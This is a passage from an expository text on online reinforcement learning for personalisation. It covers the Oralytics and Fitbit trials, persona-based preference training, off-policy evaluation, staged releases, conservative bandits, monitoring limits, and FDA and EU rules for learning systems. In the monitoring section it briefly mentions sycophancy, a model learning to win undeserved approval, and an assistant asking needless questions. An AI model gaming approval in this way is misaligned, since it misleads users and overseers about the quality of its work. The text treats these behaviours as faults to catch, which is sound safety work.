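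Oralytics uses a similar algorithm to encourage people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial that enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024. Each patient took part for 70 days and had an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing. Twice a day, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt before the patient's usual brushing time. It based each decision on the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts, and whether the patient had opened the app the day before.

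The reward combined the quality of the next brushing, measured in seconds, with an estimate of how the prompt would affect later brushing. That estimate addresses the problem in the earlier reminder example, where an ordinary contextual bandit tires people out because it counts only the immediate effect. Every Sunday, the system used all the patients' data to update one shared model.

A clinical trial has to follow a plan fixed in advance, so the team wanted to avoid improvised repairs. Every morning, the system prepared a schedule for each patient's next 70 days, which the phone could use if it received no newer one. If the system couldn't produce a schedule, it sent each prompt with a probability of 50%. If data were missing or malformed, it saved them but left them out of the updates. The trial needed all three safeguards. The service failed twice, for two days each time, affecting 23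 patients in November and 24 in January.

The safeguards didn't address badly timed prompts. Patients had stated their usual brushing times before the trial, and the system never updated those times. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) later examined 1,808 half-days in which a patient both received a prompt and brushed. In 47.6% of them, the patient brushed before the prompt arrived. Some patients' habits had changed, and others had never brushed at the times they gave.

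Gullapalli and colleagues' solution is to fit each person a small regression model that predicts when they will next brush. The model starts from other participants' data and updates as the person brushes, so it is a form of partial pooling. One version sends the prompt ahead of the predicted time by a multiple of the model's uncertainty. If the prediction is 7:30, the uncertainty is 40 minutes and the multiple is 1.5, the prompt goes out at 6:30. As the model becomes more certain, the prompt moves closer to the predicted time.

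On the recorded data, the original prompt times fell within the three hours before brushing in 42.5% of cases, and the best personal models raised this to 53.8%. For a five-hour limit, the share rose from 52.6% to 71.2%, but sending everyone's prompts earlier, without any personal model, would have achieved more than half of that gain. The simple regression did better than a decision tree or a neural network, probably because each person supplied so little data. These figures measure only timing, not whether better-timed prompts make people brush better.

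A new Oralytics trial uses this method, and Gullapalli and colleagues report that its early timing results agree with their tests. According to Tundra Space's copy of the trial's registration, *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, the trial will include 230 people and run until September 2027. Everyone gets the toothbrush and an app that records their brushing, but only one group gets the coaching. The trial can therefore show whether the coaching as a whole works, but not whether personalised prompts work better than ordinary ones.

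### Whether the personalisation is real

An algorithm can seem to have learned a user's habits when the apparent pattern is due to chance. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) noticed this problem in a HeartSteps trial with 91 users. For one user, the algorithm soon predicted that suggestions would always help. For another, it predicted that they would help only when the user's recent step counts at that time of day had been steady.

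Both patterns could be due to chance even though they lasted for weeks, because each prediction reuses all the earlier data, so an early run of luck can affect the predictions for a long time. Looking at many users also makes it more likely that some will show a striking pattern by chance. If each of the 91 users has a 5% probability of showing one by chance, about four or five will.

To test whether a pattern could be due to luck, Ghosh and colleagues first define a score for how striking it is. They then simulate the trial many times with users for whom the supposed difference doesn't exist, and let the same algorithm learn from them. If the simulated trials often score as high as the real one, luck is enough to explain the pattern.

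Trella and colleagues applied this method to Oralytics, with 500 simulated trials for each of 16 situations. The algorithm had learned to send evening prompts to people who had brushed for only about 28 seconds on average in the past week, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. The simulations without a real effect rarely produced such a strong trend. The same was true of its finding that morning prompts didn't help people who already brushed for about 100 seconds, had received more prompts and had opened the app. The algorithm also seemed to have learned that morning prompts helped people who brushed poorly, had received more prompts and hadn't opened the app, but the simulations produced similar trends by chance.

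This is good evidence that the algorithm learned when to send prompts, but not that it learned about individuals, because the shared model treats everyone in the same situation alike.

Trella and colleagues also simulated the trial with a separate model for each patient. Average brushing quality was 69.4 seconds, compared with 69.7 for the shared model, a small but statistically clear difference. Among patients who brushed less, at the 25th percentile, there was no detectable difference. Choosing between separate and shared models hardly mattered in this simulation, although the simulated patients may have differed less from one another than real patients do.

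### A larger test with step counts

Showing that an algorithm has learned something is easier than showing that users benefit. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of user benefit, a Google trial with users of its Fitbit activity trackers. The trial randomly assigned 13,463 people to receive no messages, random messages, messages chosen by a fixed rule based on an initial survey, or messages chosen by a contextual bandit. The bandit chose daily among six message themes and two delivery times. Its reward was the change in steps over the next 24 hours relative to the person's usual level, and it retrained every week on data from the whole group.

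In the first month, people in the bandit group gained 218 more steps a day than those with random messages, and 238 more than those with the fixed rule. In the second month, which was the main test, these advantages fell to 147 and 135 steps and were no longer statistically significant. None of Lee and colleagues' four primary comparisons was significant. The bandit group gained 210 more steps than the group without messages, about 4% of the starting average of 5,618, but this was not a primary comparison.

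The analysis also included only 7,711 people, or 57% of those enrolled, because the others withdrew, proved ineligible or supplied too little data. People who keep wearing a tracker for two months may respond differently from those who stop. The article also gives conflicting figures for how many messages the algorithm chose at random. Its formula implies 70% to 80%, but the next sentence implies 20% to 30%. If the higher range is right, the trial tested only weak personalisation, because the algorithm chose most messages at random.

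Asking people whether a system feels personal is not a reliable way to check whether it is. In the exit survey, 11% of the people who had received no messages still gave a favourable rating for how well the messages suited them, compared with 37% of the bandit group, 27% of the random group and 24% of the fixed-rule group.

### Learning from a user's replies and history

When the system is a language model, its possible actions are whole answers, and much of what it learns about a user comes from the user's own words. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, presents an approach called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, which uses those words in two ways.

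In the first method, the model rewrites an unsatisfactory answer using the user's reply. If the user asks for more details, for example, the rewrite adds them. The system treats the rewrite as better than the original. In the second, a model summarises the user's past conversations in a short description, called a persona. The system generates 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores them using the persona. The system treats the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring answer as rejected.

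Both methods train the model by direct preference optimization, which needs only such pairs. If y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, x the conversation and p the persona, training raises

log [π(y⁺ | x, p) / π₀(y⁺ | x, p)] − log [π(y⁻ | x, p) / π₀(y⁻ | x, p)],

where π is the model and π₀ a frozen copy of it from before training. The model therefore learns to prefer one answer for a user with this persona, and can learn the opposite preference for a user with a different one. All users share the same weights, and the persona in the prompt makes the difference between them.

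Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3, compared the new answers with ChatGPT's original ones, judging how well each suited the user's history, how well each followed the request, and which the user would prefer overall. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won when its prompt contained no persona.

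| Training | Suits the user | Follows the request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Rewrites without the user's reply | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| Rewrites guided by the user's reply | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| Rewards without the user's history | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| Rewards based on the user's history | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |

Most of the overall improvement didn't depend on knowing the user. Training with history-based rewards gained 18.8 points, while training with general rewards gained 15.4. The user's history mattered more for whether an answer suited them, where it added 8.3 points.

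Adding a persona to the prompt raised the untrained model's score for suiting the user only slightly, from 38.2 to 39.8. For the model trained on guided rewrites, adding the persona raised that score from 54.6 to 62.5. But it also slightly lowered the scores for following the request, perhaps because the model gave too much weight to old preferences.

The users themselves never judged the new answers. In a further test, ten people judged on behalf of users they didn't know, and preferred the trained models to the original Llama more than 70% of the time. In the training data, Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama but kept the users' replies, so a complaint could refer to a fault that the new answer didn't have. This mismatch may partly explain why filtering was so important. Training on guided rewrites gained 23.4 points in the user-based test with filtering,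 but only 2.5 without it.

Training on the same amount of data worked better when it came from 1,268 users than when it came from ten. Learning from many people apparently helps a model adapt to each of them, much as other people's brushing times helped start each patient's model in Oralytics.

### Memories, adapters and changing preferences

A system can store what it learns about a user in notes, such as a persona, or in weights, such as a LoRA adapter. A new adapter initially leaves the shared model's answers unchanged, so a new user gets the ordinary model, as in partial pooling. Adapters need much more storage than notes, but the amount is manageable. An adapter with 20 million two-byte numbers takes 40 megabytes, or 40 terabytes for a million users. A 200-word persona takes about one kilobyte, or one gigabyte for a million users.

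In the 2026 experiments described earlier, Kleine Buening and colleagues' model adapted quickly to one simulated user, but a single false lesson ruined one of Kongsilp's adapters. An adapter for one user would often have few good examples to outweigh such a lesson, and mistakes are harder to find in weights than in notes. Notes are therefore better for stated facts and preferences, such as a wish for short answers. Adapters are better for habits that are hard to put into words, once there are enough examples to test them.

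Old information can be harmful in either form. A system can handle gradual change by giving less weight to old results. Suppose the health app reduces the weight of each user's record by 10% a week. The user with four successes in four trials has an estimate of 0.625. If the app sends them no reminders for ten weeks, their record will count as only about 1.4 trials, and their estimate will fall to about 0.55. With partial pooling, forgetting moves a user's estimate back toward the population average instead of leaving the system with no estimate.

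A user may also have different preferences for different tasks. Jin and colleagues found users who liked step-by-step reasoning in mathematics but quick answers to everyday questions. A single note such as "prefers detail" would be wrong for the everyday questions. The note should record when the preference applies, and the user should be able to see and correct it.

### Privacy and unequal benefit

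Personalisation requires a record of each user, but not necessarily a full history. The estimate of 0.625 requires only the number of successes and the number of trials. Li and colleagues reduced more than a thousand facts about each Yahoo reader to six numbers, partly to limit storage and retrieval. A persona is harder to limit, because a summary of someone's conversations may mention an illness or a divorce that is irrelevant to how they like their answers.

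Deleting one person's data is easy if it exists only in their own notes, counts or adapter. With a shared LinUCB model, a company that has stored each person's contributions to A and b separately can subtract them and get exactly the coefficients that the other users' data would give. A large neural network has no such sums, so removing someone's influence exactly may require retraining it without their data. Companies should therefore keep personal facts out of shared weights from the start, especially because a shared model might repeat them to someone else.

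A system keeps treating people who refuse to share their data as new users. They lose little if their preferences are typical, but much more if they aren't. In Jin and colleagues' sample of 5,000 users, 50% seemed to prefer long, informative answers and 36% short ones. A model that gives everyone long answers suits the larger group, so users who prefer short ones lose more by opting out.

Users who give little feedback can benefit less, even if they agree to share everything. Jin and colleagues trained only on people with enough conversations and meaningful feedback. Lee and colleagues' analysis left out people who rarely wore their trackers, and about 86% of those who remained were women. A shared model best fits the people who supply the most data, so developers should check results for new users, unusual users and those who give little feedback, as well as the average.

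### Whether users can tell that an update helped

A system could avoid some of these problems by letting each user accept or reject changes to their own version, but users would need to recognise a bad update. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether 280 people could do this with a simple computer game where an agent collected coloured balls and avoided lava. Participants knew how many points each event was worth.

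In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its moves. The system then picked, from a set of ready-made policies, the one that best matched their corrections. One group got the new policy automatically. The others chose between the old and new policies after seeing them side by side on the board where they had made their corrections, a random board, or the board on which the two policies' scores differed most.

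Updates often did harm. In the group that got updates automatically, the new policy scored better on the corrected board 74% of the time, but better on average across 18 boards only 65% of the time. When an update was worse overall, people who saw the corrected board made the right choice 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. People who saw the board with the largest difference were right 73% of the time.

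The participants did not notice this weakness. Those who saw the corrected board rated the comparison higher for how well it showed the effect of their feedback, but it showed that effect only in the one situation where the update was most likely to look good.

A real product can't copy this method exactly, because finding the board with the largest difference in score requires a correct score for every situation. If the company had those scores, it wouldn't need to ask the user. It could instead show the user a few situations where the old and new versions behave most differently. Finding these requires no score. For a writing assistant that has just learned to be brief, they might include a condolence letter as well as the work email that the user corrected.

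## Testing, releasing and withdrawing updates

A user who compares the old and new versions of a writing assistant can judge a few letters. A company that is about to give the new version to everyone needs stronger evidence, and a way back if that evidence turns out to be misleading. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Record every decision, with the probability that the policy gave it.
2. Use these records to estimate how well the new version would have done.
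3. Run a fixed set of tests on the new version.
4. Release it to a small random share of users.
5. Compare their results with those of users who still have the old version.
6. Expand the release, or restore the old checkpoint.

The second and third steps put no users at risk, so they should catch as many bad updates as possible.

### What to record

The record of a decision should include the inputs the policy received, the action, its probability, the checkpoint, and a code that links the decision to any later feedback. The probability is easy to overlook because the product works without it. Once the policy has changed, the company can recover the probability only if it kept both the checkpoint and the exact inputs. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) warns that some data from digital trials are permanently lost unless the team explicitly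 saves them. It adds that Oralytics, the toothbrushing trial, kept its probabilities within a range fixed in advance, partly to make later analysis easier.

The company should also check that the recorded probabilities are accurate. If the log gives option B a probability of 10% for each of 500 new users, about 50 of them should have seen B, give or take seven. If 80 did, something such as a filter that replaces some actions is changing the policy's decisions before they reach the screen.

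### Estimating results from the log

Suppose a company has 500 new users and 500 regular ones. Its policy showed option B to 10% of the new users, and 30 of those 50 people succeeded at their task. It showed B to 50% of the regular users, and 50 of those 250 succeeded. In total, 80 of the 300 people who saw B (27%) succeeded.

That figure is too low as an estimate for showing B to everyone. B worked for 60% of the new users, who make up half of all users but only a sixth of those who saw B. Inverse propensity scoring corrects for this by dividing each reward by the probability of the action, as EXP3 does. A new user's success counts as 1/0.1 = 10 and a regular user's as 1/0.5 = 2, so the estimate is

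(30 × 10 + 50 × 2) / 1,000 = 40%.

*Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) gives the general set-up, with a logging policy μ that made the decisions and a target policy π that the company wants to evaluate. The estimate of the target policy's average reward over n decisions is

(1/n) Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the situation, aᵢ the action and rᵢ the reward. In the example, π is 1 for B and 0 for everything else.

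Like EXP3's estimates, this one is right on average but can be very noisy. One more success among the new users would raise it by one percentage point. Its standard error is about 5.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 51%. The company could get the same precision by showing B to about 79 randomly chosen people. If the old policy had shown B to only 1% of new users, the standard error would have been about 17 points. Engineers sometimes cap the weights to reduce the noise, but a cap of 5 would lower this estimate to 25%.

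The method fails completely where the old policy never tried the action. If no new user had seen B, the formula would give 10%, as if B had failed for all of them, and a longer log wouldn't correct the error. A company should list the situations in which the new version would take an action the old one never took, and test those separately. The method can't use logs from UCB1 or LinUCB, which choose actions deterministically, but it can use logs from Thompson sampling, which picks actions at random with probabilities the method can use.

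### Doubly robust estimates

The company could instead train a model to predict the reward for each action and average its predictions. This is less noisy, but any error in the model goes straight into the estimate. A doubly robust estimate starts with the predictions and uses the weighted log to correct them:

(1/n) Σ [ r̂(xᵢ, π) + (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) × π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|xᵢ) ].

Here r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ) is the predicted reward for the logged action, and r̂(xᵢ, π) is the predicted average reward for the new policy in the same situation.

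Suppose the model predicts that B will work for 50% of new users and 20% of regular ones, for an average of 35%. Among the 50 new users who saw B, the model predicted 25 successes and there were 30. Dividing the five extra successes by 0.1 gives 50, which adds 50/1,000, or 5 percentage points, to the average. The prediction for regular users was exactly right and needs no correction, so the estimate is again 40%. Its standard error is about 3.8 points instead of 5.5.

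*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) explains that a doubly robust estimate is unbiased if either the probabilities or the predictions are accurate. For example, suppose a bug recorded the new users' probability as 20% instead of 10%. Plain weighting would then give 25%. A doubly robust estimate would still give 40% if the model correctly predicted 60% for new users, because there would be no prediction error to weight. With the model that predicts 50%, both the probability and the prediction would be wrong, and the estimate would be 37.5%.

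A company that records its own probabilities correctly benefits mainly from the lower noise. The method doesn't make up for missing coverage. Where the old policy never showed B, the estimate is only the model's prediction, and the log has no data to correct it.

Both estimates described so far evaluate a fixed version. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) also covers policies that change as they learn. It combines the doubly robust estimate with an improved form of rejection sampling. Rejection sampling keeps some logged events and discards others, much as the Yahoo researchers did. The improved form keeps more of the data but adds a small bias that the designers can control.

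Logs are less useful for systems whose actions affect later situations. An estimate based on a log of reminders sent every other day would overstate the benefit of daily reminders, unless the analysis weighted whole sequences of decisions. Language models have a similar problem with long answers, so their developers have to rely more on the next two steps.

### Tests that stay the same

A fixed test can check old skills, refusals, known faults and results for particular groups before any user sees the update. Its main weakness when updates are frequent is that small losses add up from one update to the next.

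Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the current version gets 80% right, and the company blocks an update only if the drop in score is statistically significant. If the two versions' errors are independent, the drop has to be at least about 3.5 points to block the update. An update that truly lowers accuracy by half a point will pass about 19 times out of 20. On a five-hour cycle like Composer's, twenty such updates would take just over four days and lower accuracy by ten points, even if none scored significantly worse than the version before it.

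The company can prevent this by also comparing every candidate with a reference checkpoint that stays the same for months. By the tenth update the gap would be five points, which the test would detect about 80% of the time. The company should keep some questions out of the routine tests, because developers who use the same questions to choose among many candidates will sometimes pick one that scored well by luck. A fixed test finds only the faults it covers, so it can miss a problem like GPT-4o's sycophancy.

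### Releasing to a few users

The printer company handles about 20,000 conversations a day. Suppose a new version solves 55% of problems and the old one 60%. Releasing the new version to everyone would cause 1,000 extra failures a day, compared with ten if it went to only 1% of users. The company should randomly assign users, rather than single conversations, to versions, so that each person uses only one version and the company can trace later complaints to it.

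A small release also produces little evidence. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting a five-point difference takes about 1,500 verified outcomes per version. If the company kept phoning only 0.5% of customers, it would reach one person with the new version a day and need four years. If each day it phoned all 200 customers with the new version and 200 with the old one, it would need about eight days. So the company should move most of its checking to the trial group.

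Detecting rare harms requires testing on more users. If the new version does something serious in one conversation in 1,000, there is only an 18% chance that it will happen on the first day. The company would need about 3,000 conversations without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. A 1% release is good for catching crashes and large drops in quality, and the company can look for smaller or rarer problems as it expands the release to 10% and then to half of its users.

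Withdrawing a faulty update takes more than reloading the old weights. The faulty version may have written notes about users, changed their adapters or left schedules on their phones, and the old checkpoint will use any of these that remain. Emails the assistant has already sent can't be recalled. Feedback collected by the faulty version is off-policy for the restored one and should stay out of the next update until someone has examined it. If the reward that led to the fault hasn't changed, further learning will probably bring the fault back.

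### Conservative bandits

Staged release limits how many people meet a bad update. Conservative bandits limit how much total reward a system can lose while it explores. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) requires the learner's total reward to stay above a fixed percentage of what a trusted default would have earned, at every point in time. After t decisions, the condition is

total reward ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t,

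where μ₀ is the default's average reward and α is the shortfall the company will accept.

Suppose the default fix works 60% of the time and α is 5%. After 1,000 decisions, the default would have solved about 600 problems, so the learner must have solved at least 570. Each use of the default adds 0.60 − 0.57 = 0.03 to the learner's allowance, and each failed trial of a new fix uses up 0.57. Until there is data on the new fix, the learner must count every trial as a failure, so it can make one trial in every 20 decisions. As successes come in, it can use a cautious estimate of the fix's success rate instead, calculated as the average minus a margin for uncertainty. Once that estimate is above 57%, the learner can use the new fix freely.

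A simpler method, which *Conservative Bandits* calls BudgetFirst, uses only the default until it has built up a large enough allowance for lost successes to cover all the learning that follows. If learning could lose 300 successes, building that allowance would take 10,000 decisions. Switching back and forth between the default and a form of UCB did significantly better.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) applies the same idea to decisions that depend on the user, with a company's existing strategy as the default. It first assumes that the company knows how well its strategy performs, which is often roughly true, and then drops this assumption. A company can also keep a small random group of users on the default permanently to measure its current performance. Otherwise, if a software update makes every fix less effective, the company will judge the learner by a standard that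 the default no longer meets.

*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) suggests health care and investment as uses. The guarantee suits investment better, because an investor can make up a loss on one stock with a gain on another. Like regret, it covers only the measured reward, regardless of who bears the losses, which matters much more for patients. The allowance also grows over time, reaching 30,000 successes after a million decisions in this example, and more if the learner has been beating the default. A system with a good record could therefore fail badly for weeks without breaking the rule.

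### Why frequent updates strain A/B tests

Live learning interferes with each part of an ordinary A/B test, in which a company compares two fixed versions and looks at the result once, after a number of observations chosen in advance.

Developers who can stop a bad release want to check its results early and often. If two versions are equally good and developers test for a difference at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, the chance that at least one test shows a significant difference is about 19%. Testing at the 0.5% level each time would keep that chance below 5%, but each test would need about 70% more data to be as likely to detect a real difference. Sequential tests, which statisticians designed for repeated checks, need less extra data.

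Testing many releases produces false positives, just as checking the results of one test many times does. A system updated every five hours goes through about 34 updates a week. Even if none of them changed anything, about one a week would look like a statistically significant improvement.

The updates also come too quickly to measure the effect of each one. Detecting a rise from 60% to 61% takes about 38,000 observations per version. Even if the printer company could verify every outcome, it would need almost four days to collect them, and a system that updates every five hours would release 18 more updates in that time.

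If the company lets the new version keep learning during the test, the result is an average over many checkpoints. Suppose the new version is three points better than the old one for four days and then two points worse for three. Its average for the week is almost one point better, although the current checkpoint is worse. A learner that serves 1% of users also gets only 1% of the feedback, so the test may not show how it would behave with feedback from all users.

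Some harms appear only after all of these tests have ended. If code fails a month after a programmer accepts it, the assistant will have gone through about 144 checkpoints by then. The company therefore needs a group of users who stay on one frozen checkpoint for months, apart from urgent security fixes. Comparing them with everyone else tests the whole process of learning and releasing, though it can't identify which update caused a problem. The frozen group misses improvements, so the company should keep it small and change its members from time to time.

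### Limits that stop learning automatically

Software has to monitor the system between tests. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that without dedicated monitoring, failures in online learning systems can spread quickly and silently. The right limits depend on the product, but the table gives reasonable starting values.

| What to watch | Example of a limit | Automatic response |
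|---|---|---|
| Missing or malformed feedback | 5% of an hour's records | Skip the update |
| Recorded probabilities | Actions occur much more or less often than the log implies | Skip the update and set the data aside |
| Distance from the reference checkpoint | Twice the largest distance in any approved release | Stop learning |
| How often the system takes each kind of action | Outside last month's range | Stop learning |
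| Approval and verified outcomes | Approval rises while outcomes get worse | Stop learning and restore the old checkpoint |
| Serious harm | One confirmed case | Restore the old checkpoint and call a person |

The fourth limit would have caught the steep fall in Composer's edits, and the fifth is the best protection against a model learning to win undeserved approval.

Limits also produce false alarms. If the software checks 20 measures every hour and reacts to anything more than three standard deviations from normal, chance alone will cause about 1.3 alarms a day. Waiting for two bad readings in a row removes nearly all of them if the readings are independent, but it delays the response by an hour. Pausing learning for an hour usually does little harm because users keep the current version, so the limit that triggers a pause can be strict. Restoring an old checkpoint disrupts users more,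 so it should require stronger evidence, except where someone could get hurt.

A system also needs a fallback for when it can't make its normal decision. In Oralytics, Trella and colleagues' fallback was to send prompts at random. These prompts did not depend on anything the system had learned, but their probabilities were known, so researchers could still use the data for estimates like those above. Random choice is acceptable for a toothbrushing reminder, but for a robot or a drug dose, the fallback should be an action known to be safe.

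### Medical devices in the United States

For some products, the law also restricts which updates a company may release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale, and a significant change normally requires another submission. Since December 2022, *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code has allowed a manufacturer to get changes approved in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". A change consistent with the plan needs no new submission. The FDA can approve a plan only if the device remains safe and effective without any of the changes. It may also set performance requirements and require the manufacturer to notify people if the device stops working as intended.

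The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that the guidance is not binding. The firm reports that changes should be specific, limited and verifiable, and that the plan should state how often updates may occur, whether they are automatic, and whether they apply to every device or only locally. A change outside the plan, or one that fails the plan's criteria, needs a new submission.

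This works well for occasional retraining. A plan for a heart monitor might allow a monthly update on new recordings if the updated monitor still detects 95% of irregular heartbeats in a fixed test and does no worse for older patients. Reading signals from a new kind of sensor would need a separate entry in the plan or a new submission.

The plan suits continuous learning less well. A device that becomes good enough only by learning from its users can't qualify, because it must be safe and effective before any change. Reinforcement learning can also produce behaviour that nobody thought to describe, such as Composer's needless questions. If every patient has a separate adapter, the plan's tests have to cover thousands of local versions. A manufacturer that wants to show that a later device is equivalent to one that has since changed must compare it with the version the FDA originally cleared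 or approved.

Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes an FDA discussion paper from August 2026, which asks whether the agency should accept more uncertainty before these devices are released in return for more monitoring afterwards. The paper notes that the devices can change through their prompts, retrieval methods and guardrails as well as the underlying model. Comments closed on 19 October. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper is not even draft guidance, so it changes no current requirement.

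### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and lending as well as safety components of products such as medical devices. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will affect the system's later inputs. The appliedAI Institute's practical guide, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, uses a hiring assistant as its example. The same problem arises in the earlier lending example.

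Before release, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, which the developer carries out itself for many uses. *Article 43*, on the European Commission's website, requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". A change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as a substantial modification if the developer predetermined it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

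These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement doesn't mention Article 43, but that article has little effect until the other duties start. The Omnibus left Article 43's rule on learning systems unchanged. It also moved machinery, which would probably include the hospital's delivery robots, out of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

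Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Neither the article nor its explanatory recital settles whether new weights count as a change of design, which is a problem for a system that updates every night. A lending model could learn for years without an assessment if new weights never count, but it would lose its exemption at the first update if they always do.

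The Omnibus also now allows developers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias when no other data will do. For systems that aren't high-risk, the regulation specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs.

| | US medical devices | EU high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer sets out in advance | The changes, the methods for testing them and their likely effects | The changes to the system and its performance |
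| What needs a new review | A change outside the plan, or one that fails its criteria | A substantial modification that wasn't determined in advance |
| Feedback loops | Not mentioned in the statute | The developer must reduce the risk of bias |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Begins in December 2027 or August 2028 |

Both systems require a developer to describe changes before receiving the feedback that will cause them. The developer can't list the model's future weights, and a promise that "the model will improve with use" would cover almost any change. A useful description would specify the sources of feedback, the kinds of decision the system may make, the longest time between full tests, the minimum score for each group of users, and the limits at which learning must stop. An update within these bounds could be released without a new review, while a new source of feedback or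 kind of decision would need one. It is still unclear whether regulators will accept this for a system that changes several times a day.
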